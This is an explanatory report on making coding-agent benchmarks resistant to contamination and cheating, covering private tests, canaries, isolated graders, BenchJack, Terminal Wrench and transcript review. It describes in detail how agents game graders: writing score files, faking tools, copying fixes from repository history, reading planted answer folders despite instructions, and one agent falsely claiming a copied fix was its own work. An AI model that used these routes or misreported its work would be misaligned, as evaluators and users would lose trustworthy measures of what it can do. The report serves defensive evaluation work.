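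They also compared the tasks with 499,647 records from 93 public datasets, first by matching repository versions and task identifiers, then by looking for similar text and code. A model reviewed the closest pairs and found no duplicates, although some tasks changed the same component as a public task. The researchers still monitor the original projects because a maintainer could later add the same feature, which would make an answer public.

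This kind of benchmark takes a lot of work to build. Thirty-nine engineers contributed tasks, but the final 100 came from only 17 of them. Most of the underlying projects are public, so models have probably trained on their code. An agent that scores high can make a change it hasn't seen before, but it may do so in a codebase it partly remembers.

The private tasks have not stayed entirely within Toptal either. The researchers ran seven models five times on each task, and every run sent the task description and parts of the code to a model provider. Those exchanges did not include the reference solutions or most of the grading. How private the 76 tasks remain depends on what the providers do with their logs.

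If the public tasks leak into training data, the leak may not be detectable from the benchmark scores. Judging by the spread of Claude Opus 5.5's scores, the gap between scores on the 24 public tasks and the 76 private tasks would have to be about 11 points to be distinguishable from chance. A larger public set would make leaks easier to detect, but it would leave fewer tasks private.

Disagreement between two benchmarks is a poor substitute for this comparison. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is within a point of the leaders on DeepSWE, but scored 32.5% on ExpertCrowd-SWE, where Opus 5.5 scored 67.3%. Contamination could produce such a pattern, but so could differences in the tasks or harness, ExpertCrowd-SWE's use of partial credit, or its selection of tasks that are difficult for current models.

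### Tasks dated after training

A model can't have trained on a fix that did not exist when its training data ended. LiveCodeBench therefore records when each contest problem appeared, so that an evaluator can count only the problems that came after a model's cutoff. SWE-bench-Live does something similar for repositories. According to *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025), an automated system collects recent issues and builds an environment for each, so the benchmark can keep growing. SWE-rebench also collects its tasks automatically, and *SWE-rebench* (2025) describes a leaderboard for which the benchmark's team runs the models under the same conditions.

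Choosing recent tasks protects a benchmark only until a developer trains a model on newer data. A task from March 2026 is new to a model whose training data ends that January, but a model whose data ends in June may have been trained on the fix. If each model is tested on the tasks newer than its own data, one model's set may be easier than the other's. Testing both only on tasks from after June makes the comparison fair but may leave few tasks. With 50 tasks, the size of SWE-rebench's September 2025 set, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way.

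A task may also have been public before its recorded date. *SGAnalog* (2026), a benchmark of circuit designs, records the date of each design's saved version but warns that an earlier version may already have been public. Similarly, a programmer may discuss a code fix or publish a draft of it months before the project accepts it. Evaluators also depend on the model's developer to give a correct cutoff date that accounts for any later training.

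### Encryption and marker strings

In 2023, Jacovi and colleagues proposed an easy way to keep published tests out of training data. The designer puts the files in a password-protected archive and publishes the password beside it. A person can open the archive in seconds, but a crawler will usually collect only unreadable data. Ordinary compression isn't enough, because some crawlers unpack compressed files.

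Jacovi and colleagues paired this with a "no derivatives" licence, which forbids people from distributing altered versions. The licence is meant to stop people from unpacking the tests and posting them as plain text. It doesn't mention training, and it works only if people respect it. The researchers assumed that developers want clean tests and won't cheat deliberately, because a published password can't stop a developer who wants the answers.

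Encryption helps little when the original fix is already public. Jacovi and colleagues also advised against using material that appears online with its solution, advice that would rule out nearly every SWE-bench task. OpenAI still recommended password protection in 2026, and it remains sensible for newly written tasks that a designer wants to publish.

A marker string, often called a canary, is a long random sequence that the designer places in every benchmark file. *BetterBench* (2024), a guide to good benchmark practice, gives two uses for it. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove any file that contains it. If they don't, the designer may be able to detect the omission, because a model that reproduces the string has probably trained on something that contained it.

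The best-known canary belongs to BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks. jmason.ie's *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024) reports that GPT-4's base model and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could both reproduce it. The GPT-4 model also reproduced large parts of the code for several of the tasks. This is stronger evidence that the benchmark was in its training data, because a model might learn the canary from a page that only discusses it.

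A model that doesn't reproduce the canary string may still have seen the tests. It may have seen the string without memorising it, or learned a task from a forum post that left the string out. The string also can't mark material that was public before the benchmark, such as the original pull request. Many designers never add a canary. *Excess Separability* lists four widely used benchmarks without one, including MMLU, a large set of exam questions.

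Designers can use a canary string to detect leaks from a private split, but they should give that split its own string. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of discrimination by AI agents, uses the same string in its public repository and its private tasks. A model that reproduces the string may have trained only on the public files, so the designers couldn't conclude that the private tasks leaked unless they knew that the developer never had the repository. If the private tasks had their own string, a model's reproducing it would be enough to suggest a leak.

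### The dispute over private tests

Keeping tasks secret is the most direct protection against memorisation, but it makes mistakes in them harder to find. OpenAI was able to read SWE-bench Pro's public tasks, and estimated that about 30% were broken. Outsiders can't check the 858 held-out tasks this way. If the same share of those are broken, about 257 tasks are causing errors in models' scores that outsiders can't demonstrate.

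*Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026), a coding benchmark, publishes its tasks, environments, tests and reference solutions so that anyone can rerun a task and look for errors. But this also lets developers of later models train on all of them.

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues propose a compromise: keep a benchmark's content private and make its design public. The content includes the questions, answers and scoring rules. The design is what the benchmark claims to measure and the evidence that it does so. They base this on the SAT, an American university entrance exam. Its current questions are secret, but its publisher releases detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades.

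The argument for secrecy draws on economic models of incentives. If developers don't know exactly what earns points, they have more reason to improve their AI model in general and less reason to prepare it for particular questions. But in some of these economic models, openness works better because people respond to a clear target by making real improvements.

Private benchmarks can also create conflicts of interest for whoever holds the tests. Truong and colleagues describe one at Scale AI, which built SWE-bench Pro and runs a set of private leaderboards called SEAL. Scale also supplies training data to AI developers. If that data resembles the private tests, those developers' models could score better without anyone leaking a question. Truong and colleagues don't show that this has changed a score. OpenAI has a more direct conflict when it builds private tests for its own models.

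Secrecy doesn't prevent selective reporting either. Truong and colleagues cite a report that Meta tried 27 versions of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on anonymous replies, and published only the best result. The prompts came from users and changed constantly, so Llama 4 couldn't have memorised them, but publishing only the best result still inflated the score.

Publishing a code benchmark's design while keeping its tasks private would not have revealed most of the faults OpenAI found, because they were in individual tasks. For example, one test required a name that the task description never mentioned. Someone other than the benchmark's holder has to read the private tasks to find such faults.

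### Giving auditors access without publishing the tests

A holder can let a few outside auditors read the tests under an agreement not to share them. The auditors don't need to see every task, since a random sample of 100 held-out tasks would let them estimate a fault rate near 30% to within about 9 points. The holder shouldn't choose the sample, and the auditors shouldn't work for a company whose models the benchmark ranks.

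Publishing a few tasks also helps. Outsiders can inspect the 24 public tasks of ExpertCrowd-SWE and their graders, and judge how carefully the engineers worked. But they have to trust that the other 76 are similar. Vrdoljak and colleagues plan to have an independent judge check the graders on a sample of runs, and to publish how often the judge and the graders disagree.

Holders can also release old tasks when they replace them, which lets outsiders check past scores. To show that nobody has altered the tasks since they were first used, holders can publish a digest of each file at the start. A digest reveals nothing useful about a test, but it won't match if the file has changed.

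A neutral organisation can run the whole evaluation. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) does this for face recognition. Companies submit their software, and NIST runs it on images they never see and publishes detailed results. The tests never leave NIST, so no company can log them. To get the same protection, AI developers would have to hand over their models, which most treat as trade secrets.

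Cryptography might allow testing without either side handing anything over. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) describes TRUCE, which uses protected hardware and joint computation to run a test while keeping both the questions and the model confidential. Such systems require extra computation and fail if the keys leak. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed independent testing on private data as an unsolved problem. Coding agents are harder to test this way than models that only answer questions, because an agent may call the model hundreds of times and run programs in between.

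## Testing the grading pipeline before release

A benchmark can have fair tests, hidden answers and a separate grading container, and still give full marks to an empty submission because of a mistake in how the parts connect. The designer can find many such mistakes before release by grading submissions whose correct verdict is already known. The work has six steps:

1. List everything the agent can write and everything the grader later reads or runs, and repair each overlap.
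2. Grade the reference solution, which must pass.
3. Grade an unchanged environment, in which nobody has done any work. It must fail.
4. Grade plausible wrong solutions, which must fail.
5. Grade deliberate attempts to fool the grader, which must also fail.
6. After every repair, repeat the earlier steps, because the repair may open a new route or reject correct work.

The four trial submissions in steps 2 to 5 are useful only together, because a grader that rejected everything would get steps 3 to 5 right and one that accepted everything would get step 2 right.

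Houlamy and colleagues ran all four trials on every task they converted to SplitBench. Each wrong solution had to get the same verdict from SplitBench as from the original grader. A new benchmark has no earlier grader to match, so every wrong solution should fail.

Houlamy and colleagues tried 429 deliberate attacks. The original graders accepted 230 of them (54%), and SplitBench accepted none. In one task, the agent was supposed to fix a security fault in a file, and the attack deleted the file instead. The 230 is more informative than the zero, because SplitBench included a task only if every attack written for it had been rejected. The agent that converted each task also wrote the attacks for it. The two conversion mistakes that new attackers later exposed were not caught in these trials, and Houlamy and colleagues advise anyone who skips a later attack campaign to have a person read each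 conversion.

Some faults appear only if the designer repeats a trial or changes what is submitted. A test that fails at random one time in ten will probably pass the reference solution on a single run, but has only a 35% chance of passing it ten times in a row (0.9¹⁰). The grader may correctly fail an unchanged environment but pass an empty file, a malformed file or a program that crashes, so the designer should submit those too.

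### An audit of a small benchmark

Suppose a benchmark has 20 tasks in which the agent repairs an invoicing program written in Python. The agent works as root. When it stops, the harness copies the tests into the agent's container, runs a grading script there, and reads the score from a file.

The designer first lists what the agent can write. Since the agent is root, that is everything in the container. The designer then goes through the grading script and marks whatever it reads or runs:

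| What the grader reads or runs | How the agent could misuse it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Sample invoices in the project folder | Replace them with easier ones | The grader supplies its own copies |
| Settings for the test tool | Change how the tool reports results | Use the original settings and discard added ones |
| Python and the test tool | Install versions that report success | Install clean copies in a separate grading container |
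| The score file | Write a passing score in advance | Write the score where neither the agent nor its code can reach, and count a missing score as zero |
| The invoicing program | Add code that interferes with the tests | Run it apart from the expected answers and compare its outputs elsewhere |

The agent can also write notes and leave a command history, but these don't need fixing because the grader never reads them. The designer can remove every overlap between what the agent can write and what the grader reads except the invoicing program, because that is the work to be graded.

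Some of what the grading script depends on won't appear in the script itself. The designer can record which files the system opens while grading the reference solution, but that record will miss a settings file that doesn't exist until an agent adds it, so the designer also has to check which file names the test tool looks for.

After repairing the overlaps, the designer runs the trial submissions on a task where the bug is that the program adds amounts in different currencies without converting them. The reference solution passes, but so does the unchanged program, because every invoice in the hidden test is in euros. The designer adds an invoice in dollars, and the unchanged program now fails.

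Next, the designer submits a wrong solution that converts every foreign currency at the dollar rate. It passes until the designer adds an invoice in yen to the tests. The reference solution then fails too, because the designer calculated the new expected total to a tenth of a cent and the program rounds to whole cents. The designer corrects the total, states the rounding rule in the task, and starts the trials again. Finally, a submission that tries to write its own score fails because its code can no longer reach the score file.

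### BenchJack's flaw classes and checklist

Checking every file by hand takes a long time on a large benchmark. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, May 2026) presents BenchJack, a tool that directs a coding agent through a similar audit. The paper also reviews earlier cases of reward hacking and sorts their causes into eight classes. The examples below come from the paper, and most of the repairs come from its checklist.

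| Class of flaw | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | On SWE-bench Verified, a settings file in the agent's patch can change test results | Grade outside the agent's environment |
| Answers shipped with the test | NetArena, a benchmark of network tasks, publishes 5,000 questions with their answers | Keep answers out of the agent's reach |
| Agent's data run as code in the grader | AgentBench, a mixed collection of tasks, runs some answers as Python code | Read answers only as data |
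| Instructions hidden in an answer to a judge model | WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, puts the answer into the judge's prompt without marking it off | Mark the answer clearly and check the verdict with fixed rules |
| Weak text matching | Some WebArena tasks accept one long answer that lists many possible values | Require an exact or nearly exact match |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | If MLE-bench's scorer hits an error, it returns no score, and a later step does not count this as a failure | Count every error as a failure |
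| Trusting reported results | FrontierSWE, a set of very long coding tasks, reads its score from a file the agent can write | Calculate and store the score out of the agent's reach |
| Excessive permissions | An AgentBench container runs as root and can control the host's container software | Grant only the access the task needs |

The checklist turns these classes into 30 yes-or-no questions. Six are about isolation, four about how the agent's data is handled, five about judge models, five about scoring, three about the evaluation logic and five about permissions. The last two are about whether the designer has reviewed the scoring code as an attacker would and has attacked the whole pipeline. One of the evaluation logic questions is whether an agent that returns nothing has been run on every task, which is similar to the unchanged-environment trial.

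BenchJack works in three stages:

1. In reconnaissance, it finds the scoring code, the task files and each point where the agent's work reaches the grader.
2. In the flaw scan, it looks for the eight classes and records where each flaw is, how serious it is and which tasks it affects. Ordinary code-checking programs help with the simpler patterns.
3. In exploit construction, it writes a program that gets the highest score it can without solving any task, then runs and improves it.

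A program that tests a suspected flaw has to use the benchmark's official starting command, a default or minimal agent, and only the information and actions available to a model during an evaluation. Running it shows whether the flaw matters, and the resulting score is easier to check than an argument about code.

Wang and colleagues used BenchJack to test ten benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench. It reported 219 flaws, and its exploits reached nearly perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks without solving a task. The exception was AgentBench, where the exploit worked on all the database tasks, but the other tasks differ too much for one method to pass them all. Isolation failures and trust in reported results each contributed to the exploits on four benchmarks. The exploits confirm only the flaws they used. Most of the 219 reported flaws affected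 either a single task or an entire benchmark.

These results measure what a deliberate attack can do, not how often models cheat. BenchJack had read the benchmark's code and had instructions to break it, while a model in an ordinary run would have to find the flaw itself and exploit it without being told to. Even on a benchmark that BenchJack broke completely, models could have earned every published score without cheating, but nobody can tell that from the scores.

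### What happened after patching

Wang and colleagues then had a coding agent patch the flaws, and the original exploits almost stopped working. But when BenchJack searched the patched benchmarks for new exploits, its success rate had fallen by more than half on only four: AgentBench, WebArena, SWE-bench Pro and OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. It broke SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench again. A designer who had tested the patches only against the old exploits would have thought both were fixed.

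Three rounds of attack and repair brought the share of exploitable tasks below 10% on four benchmarks, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. BenchJack found no further exploits on those two, but another attacker might. Wang and colleagues chose the four benchmarks because they held up after the first patch, so others may not improve as much.

They blame the repeated failures on environments that the agent and grader share, where the agent can get around any check a patch adds. They think the designer then has to move the grader out of the shared environment, because no change to its code will separate it from the agent.

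That explanation fits the design of Terminal-Bench, but the comparison supports it only moderately. Wang and colleagues compared different benchmarks after seeing which ones held up, and the benchmarks differ in many other ways. SWE-bench Pro held up even though they had listed an isolation failure among its main flaws. A later experiment ran a stronger test by repairing the same tasks with and without a separate grader.

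### Exploitable tasks in Terminal Wrench

A separate grader also does not fix mistakes in individual tasks. In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) looked for exploitable tasks in five public terminal benchmarks. They gave 1,860 tasks to agents running on Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, and told the agents to look for ways to pass without doing the intended work. The figure of over 15% quoted earlier comes from this audit.

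The researchers found 395 suspect tasks in more than 40,000 attempts. After further attacks, automated classification and manual spot checks, they confirmed that 331 were exploitable, or 17.8% of all tasks tested. The rate ranged from 12.9% to 24.0% across the five benchmarks, and was 15.7% (14 of 89) for Terminal-Bench 2.0.

Later papers from overlapping teams give different totals for the same collection of 3,632 successful attacks. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) counts 323 exploitable tasks. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) counts 409, and gives 47 of 89 for Terminal-Bench 2.0. All three counts give rates above 15%, but anyone who quotes a more exact rate should say which count it comes from.

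A judge model decided which passing attempts were exploits. People checked the first 49 tasks with at least one confirmed exploit and found no mistakes. The true number of exploitable tasks could be higher than these counts, because the attackers could not read the graders' code.

In 2,243 of the 3,632 attacks (62%), the submission passed the tests without any meaningful working logic. Only 428 (12%) replaced or altered programs or system tools. Some attacks belong to several categories, but the difference still matters when choosing a repair, because a separate grading container helps mainly against altered tools.

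Zeng and colleagues describe a task to write a program that copies a disk image. One agent's program instead made a *hard link*, a second name for the same file. The test checked that the new file existed and had the same contents, so the link passed. A better test would change the new file and check that the original stayed the same.

Fixing one exploit often leaves others open. In another task, the agent had to set up a virtual display with three screen sizes. Some agents installed empty packages with the right names, some started a dummy process that looked like the display program, and some replaced the tool that reports screen sizes with a script that printed the expected sizes. A check that caught the script would not necessarily catch the empty packages.

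Bercovich has automated this kind of attack for every new task that contributors propose to Terminal-Bench. He also suggests showing agents the names and inputs of the test functions to see whether they succeed more often than expected. A large rise in their success rate could mean agents are aiming at the tests, or that the task description leaves something out.

Finding these problems before release saves work later. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) reports that Terminal-Bench 2.1 revised 28 of the 89 tasks after community review. Scores on the old and new versions are not directly comparable, so developers have to run their models again.

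### Repeated attack and repair

Zeng and colleagues tested whether a weaker model could protect tasks against stronger ones. Their system first moves grading to a separate container. To decide which files the grader needs, it runs the reference solution in a disposable container and looks at what changed. It then repeats these steps for up to 15 rounds:

1. An attacking agent reads the grader's code and gets three attempts to pass without solving the task.
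2. If an attempt succeeds, a second agent repairs the grader, the agent's environment or the list of files that cross between them.
3. A reviewing model rejects repairs that weaken the tests or change the task.
4. The system grades a collection of known correct solutions, which must all still pass.
5. A new agent, which has seen neither the grader nor the reference solution, has to solve the task.

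GPT-5.6-Luna did the attacking and repairing on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks. Three stronger models that had taken no part in the repairs then attacked the repaired tasks. Claude Opus 5 succeeded most often, and the table gives its success rate.

| What Opus 5 tried to do | Original tasks | Separate grader only | After up to 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve the task honestly | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |
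| Cheat without help | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Cheat with a list of known exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Cheat after reading the grader's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

Moving the grader stopped most of the known exploits, which mainly replaced tools in the agent's container. It barely affected an attacker that could read the grader's code and aim its submission at a particular check. The repairs then cut that attacker's success rate by about a third. Even so, Opus 5 passed about 73 of the 102 tasks (71.6%) without solving them, counting each task where at least one of three attempts did so.

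If the grader's code is private, the 12.1% rate is closer to what a determined attacker could achieve. The 63.1% rate is more relevant when the code is public, because a model may have seen it in training or may find it online.

Each round also brought a smaller improvement than the one before. The success rate of the attacker that read the code fell by about 19 points in the first two rounds and by only 4 in the last five. A designer who stops after two rounds gets more than half of the improvement, but many exploits remain.

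The researchers also removed parts of the system to see which mattered:

| Version of the system | Honest success | Cheating after reading the grader's code |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 91.2% | 63.1% |
| Grader not moved to a separate container | 91.2% | 92.8% |
| Attacker in the repair rounds cannot read the grader | 93.8% | 91.2% |
| List of transferred files cannot change | 93.8% | 86.6% |
| No checks on repairs | 71.2% | 57.5% |

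The second row is better evidence for Wang and colleagues' explanation than their own comparison of benchmarks, because the tasks and the method were the same. Repairs achieved little while the agent and grader shared a container. The third row shows that the designer's attackers should read the grader's code, even if the agents under evaluation never will.

The last row shows why a low cheating rate can mislead. Without checks, the repairs blocked more attacks but also rejected about a fifth of the honest work that the complete system accepted. In one task, the agent had to build a command-line program that classifies images. A repair allowed only listed files to reach the grader, and all 11 known solutions still passed. But the new solver's correct program failed because part of it was in a file that wasn't on the list. The system then added that file.

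Zhong, Segal and colleagues saw a similar failure in an earlier version of this system. On KernelBench, where the task is to write faster programs for graphics processors, they tested repairs only against the reference solution. One repair blocked a legitimate way of compiling code, and nobody noticed at first because the reference solution didn't use it.

Repairing everything at once was less effective than repairing in repeated rounds. Zeng and colleagues collected up to 15 successful attacks on each task and then made a single repair, with the usual checks. After reading the code, Opus 5 succeeded in 83.3% of attempts, compared with 63.1% for the repeated rounds. In a task from Astropy, an astronomy library, the attacker disabled the function that compared numbers. The repair added a new comparison function, and the next attack replaced it. Collecting attacks on the original grader could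 not have revealed this second attack, because the new function did not exist yet.

That exchange also suggests why so many exploits remained: the submission could still alter the process that checked it, which split verification would prevent.

Recorded model costs averaged $1.45 per task, excluding preparation and some of the judging and review. The final check needs a solver, so Zeng and colleagues kept only tasks that GPT-5.6-Luna could solve, which limits the method's use on hard benchmarks. They also relied on one model, GPT-5.6-Sol, to decide which attacks counted as cheating, so its mistakes affect all the cheating rates.

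Results on KernelBench show that a claim of safety depends heavily on the attacker. Zhong, Segal and colleagues reported that attacks fell to zero, but their attackers couldn't read the grader's code, and they ran the final tests on only one task because all the tasks share a grader. Zeng and colleagues also reduced Opus 5's unaided attack success rate to zero, on 53 tasks, but the model still succeeded in 81.1% of attempts after reading the code.

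### Hand-made attacks in Multi-step SWE

Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026; a different Zeng) took a more manual approach in *Multi-step SWE*, a benchmark from November with 69 tasks. Each task is a chain of 5 to 15 large requests on the same code, such as upgrading a programming language through several versions. The developers attacked their own graders during development. For each attack that succeeded, they added a check and tested it against that attack and the reference solutions.

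| Task | Attack that worked | Missing boundary | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| File server | A background program changed the score | The agent's program could write the score | Send the score through a channel the agent cannot write to |
| Go programming tools | The submission read expected outputs and passed 62 of 133 cases | Submitted code could read the answers | Run it as an ordinary user and let only root read the answers |
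| Protocol Buffers compiler | The submission unpacked and ran the official compiler | Finished software could enter with the agent's files | Search all the agent's files, including compressed ones |
| Upgrade of a Rails website | The submission turned off warnings about outdated code | The submission controlled the evidence | Record the warnings inside the running program |
| Faster encryption library | The submission stored outputs and reused them | The speed test repeated its inputs | Change the inputs on every timed call |

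In the encryption task, stored outputs made one function appear 194 times faster, compared with 38 times for the reference solution. A speedup that far above the reference is a good reason to inspect the submission. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues found the same weakness in a KernelBench task and fixed it in nearly the same way, which suggests that any speed test with repeated inputs needs this check.

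The developers also designed tests around plausible wrong solutions. In the web page layout task, most elements have the same value for one property, so a program that always prints that value would get many individual answers right. The grader therefore gives credit for an element only if all its layout values are correct. In the Lua interpreter task, some test programs must stop with an error, so an interpreter that ignores failed checks and runs every program to the end cannot pass.

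The unchanged-environment trial has to work differently in a chain of tasks, because the agent starts each step with working code from the last one. The tests for each step's new requirements therefore include cases that the previous step's code fails, so that an agent that resubmits that code gets no credit.

This approach uses more knowledge about each task than the automated rounds do. Experienced engineers reviewed every task twice, and many of the repairs depend on details of a particular language or tool. But retesting a repair against the reference solution can miss an over-strict check, as it did on KernelBench. The list of repaired attacks also doesn't show how often a new attacker would succeed. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues measured that rate directly.

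The automated check with a new solver would be hard to use on these tasks. Of the 69 tasks, 38 were not solved by any model in four attempts, and the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 56.8% of the steps. When a new solver fails, the designer can't tell whether the repair was too strict or the task was too hard. For tasks like these, a designer can save correct solutions to the easier steps for retesting, and pay engineers who have not seen the reference solution to attempt a sample of the harder steps.

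## Checking runs for leaks and reporting the score

Attacking the benchmark before release tests only the routes the attackers think of. After models run on it, the evaluator also has transcripts of each agent's commands and the output it received. These can expose leaks the designer missed and help the evaluator decide which passes the agents earned.

### Signs of a leak

A sudden jump in one score is often the first sign of a leak, especially if the model's scores on similar benchmarks stay the same. Another sign is a correct fix after almost no exploration, since an agent normally has to open several files and reproduce a bug before it can fix it. Vaughan reports that in Zheng and colleagues' unprotected runs, some agents went to the commit that held the fix and produced correct patches with little exploration.

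A patch that matches the reference solution is also suspicious, although agents that haven't cheated will often write the same fix when a bug needs only two lines. Endor Labs, a software security company, flags any patch with a similarity score of 0.90 or more, but its staff have cleared a flagged patch after reading how the agent reached it.

Odd details are better evidence. In another case from Endor Labs, an agent's patch matched an existing fix character for character, including a comment that cited issue 366. The agent had found a fixed copy of the code in a leftover test folder. It claimed to have worked out the fix independently, but the transcript contained no earlier draft or hypothesis.

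The evaluator can also plant a file that honest work never requires and log every access to it.

| Sign | Other explanations | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| A jump in one score | The model improved | Whether similar benchmarks rose too |
| A correct fix with little exploration | An easy task or a remembered fix | Where the agent first saw the changed lines |
| A patch that matches the reference | A short fix with one natural form | Unusual comments, names and formatting |
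| Access to a planted file | A broad search that opened everything | Whether the agent used the contents |

### Poolside's weekend jump

Over a weekend in 2026, the SWE-bench Pro score of Laguna M.1, a model from the coding-model company Poolside, jumped 20%, to about 64%. The model was still in training, and that score would have put it first on the leaderboard, ahead of much larger models. Its scores on other benchmarks showed no similar jump, so the evaluators suspected reward hacking and looked for the cause.

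The repositories still contained later commits, as in the original SWE-bench images. In a task from Ansible, a program for managing servers, the agent found the fix in three steps. Poolside removed the later commits and found the same problem in Multi-SWE-bench and, to a lesser extent, SWE-bench Multilingual.

Agents kept searching after the repair. They turned to GitHub, and when Poolside blocked it, they tried web archives and package registries. Some of what they did was hard to classify. One Terminal-Bench task requires a program that draws a three-dimensional scene. The agent found a well-known small program of this kind on its author's website. That program had inspired the task but was not its solution. Poolside didn't think it could dismiss this as cheating, because connecting a new problem to a solved one is an ordinary engineering skill.

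Poolside then added an instruction not to cheat, which prohibited using online solutions or hints specific to the task and copying from other branches, tags or logs. In early tests on a version of the model especially prone to reward hacking, the instruction reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it. Poolside gives no figures for the reduction. The instruction also makes it fairer to fail an agent that disobeys.

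Poolside is also building judge models that check transcripts against a written list of offences. In early experiments, the judges were good at flagging particular kinds of reward hacking, but they catch only what is on the list. A judge that looked only for history searches would have missed the later downloads from package registries. People therefore still read samples of the runs, and Poolside found that simple improvements to the transcript viewer helped them find many more problems.

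### CAISI's review of its old transcripts

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates AI models, searched its past evaluations for cheating with a similar tool. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes how it works:

1. Three reviewer models each receive the transcript, the original grade, the intended solution, and a list of known kinds of cheating on that benchmark, with examples of what does and doesn't count.
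2. Each reviewer names any cheating it finds, gives a confidence from 1 to 10, and lists the messages that support its finding. It also marks cheating that led directly to a pass.
3. The tool combines the ratings and reports cases with an average confidence of at least 5. Ratings of 8, 6 and 2 average 5.3, so the tool would report that case.

People then checked every case of successful cheating that CAISI published. The table shows what they found, along with some common attempts that never worked. In Cybench, the agent solves security puzzles by finding a secret string. In CVE-Bench, the agent has to attack a server through one named vulnerability.

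| Benchmark | What the agents did | Successes | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, 40 tasks | Found the answer online | 4 | GPT-5 (3), o3 (1) |
| SWE-bench Verified, 498 tasks | Read a newer version of the code | 2 | o3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Satisfied the tests without a general fix | 5 | o4-mini |
| CVE-Bench, 15 tasks | Produced the required effect without the named vulnerability | Several, with no total given | Claude Opus 4, o3, o4-mini, o1, GPT-4o |
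| SWE-bench Verified | Edited the test files | 0 | Five models, most often o4-mini (8) |
| Cybench | Guessed the secret string | 0 | All 14 models |

CAISI concluded that successful cheating was fairly rare on most of its benchmarks but that attempts were much more common. For example, editing the tests never worked on SWE-bench Verified because the grader restores them. Evaluators need to count successful cheating to correct a score, and failed attempts as well to understand how a model behaves.

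Attempts can also do harm outside the benchmark. METR investigated OpenAI's July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and linked the agents' conduct mainly to an effort to understand how a scorer worked.

CAISI's counts can't be used to rank the models, because CAISI collected the transcripts for other purposes and did not run every model on the same tasks or the same number of times. The human check removed false alarms but could not find missed cases, because it covered only flagged transcripts. Finding missed cases requires reading a random sample of the unflagged transcripts, as Thaman did with 50 runs. Even if a sample of 50 contains no exploits, the true rate could be as high as about 6%.

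Deciding what to show a reviewer involves a trade-off. CAISI's reviewers struggled to tell whether an agent had passed, and wrongly flagged honest solutions until they could compare them with the intended one. In Cursor's study, Jain hid the result from the auditor, which keeps a pass or a fail from biasing its judgment. Neither group published a comparison of the two approaches.

The review also exposed faults in CAISI's instructions. CAISI had never told agents that they couldn't look up answers to Cybench puzzles, so agents that did broke no stated rule. On CVE-Bench, it had forbidden any additional information, although it considered downloading the target's source code reasonable. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that clearer rules also reduced the reviewers' false alarms. CAISI now runs its coding evaluations offline.

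### Much higher rates in newer models

The models CAISI studied date from 2025 or earlier. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu et al., 2026) reviews 3,810 passing runs by newer models on five benchmarks. Luo, Luu and their colleagues work at Scale AI, which built SWE-bench Pro.

They call a pass *unearned* if the agent didn't properly solve the task, which includes honest but wrong work that a weak test accepted. They count it as a *violation* only if the transcript shows a specific way around the task, evidence that the agent chose it knowingly, and a connection to the grade. One model makes the first judgment, a second looks for reasons to overturn it, and a third settles any disagreement.

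The highest rates came from the original SWE-bench Pro, where agents often found the reference solution in the repository history. Each row below covers tasks that every model in the comparison passed. A task counts toward the rate if any passing attempt at it contained a violation.

| Comparison | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 and Fable 5, 49 tasks | 24% | 73% |
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 104 tasks | 2% | 68% |

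The two newest models reversed this trend. Claude Fable 5.1 had violations on 11% of 36 tasks, and GPT-6 Astra on none of 96. These percentages can overstate a model's improvement because they exclude failed tasks. If a model stops copying the answer and then fails the task, that task is no longer counted. To check for this, Luo and colleagues looked only at the 36 tasks that both Fable models had passed. The older model still had violations on 67% of them, so the excluded tasks explain little of the fall. Differences in setup might explain more, because the runs did not all give agents the same access to the network and the repository history.

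Two of the researchers checked the automated judges by independently labelling 39 runs as legitimate, unearned or violations. They agreed on 31, and the judges' verdicts matched theirs on all 31. Those were presumably the clearer cases, and 31 matches out of 31 are still compatible with an error rate of nearly 10%.

### Files planted to catch cheating

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* detects cheating without a judge. It adds a folder named "admin", containing the real reference solution and hidden tests, to each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. A monitoring program logged every time an agent read or wrote one of these files. Five models attempted every task under five sets of instructions, and 2,183 of the 2,225 runs finished.

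The table gives the share of runs in which the agent accessed a planted file. The instructions become more specific from left to right.

| Model | No warning | Avoid unintended solutions | Avoid an information leak | Do not access solution or test files | Do not read the admin folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
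| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

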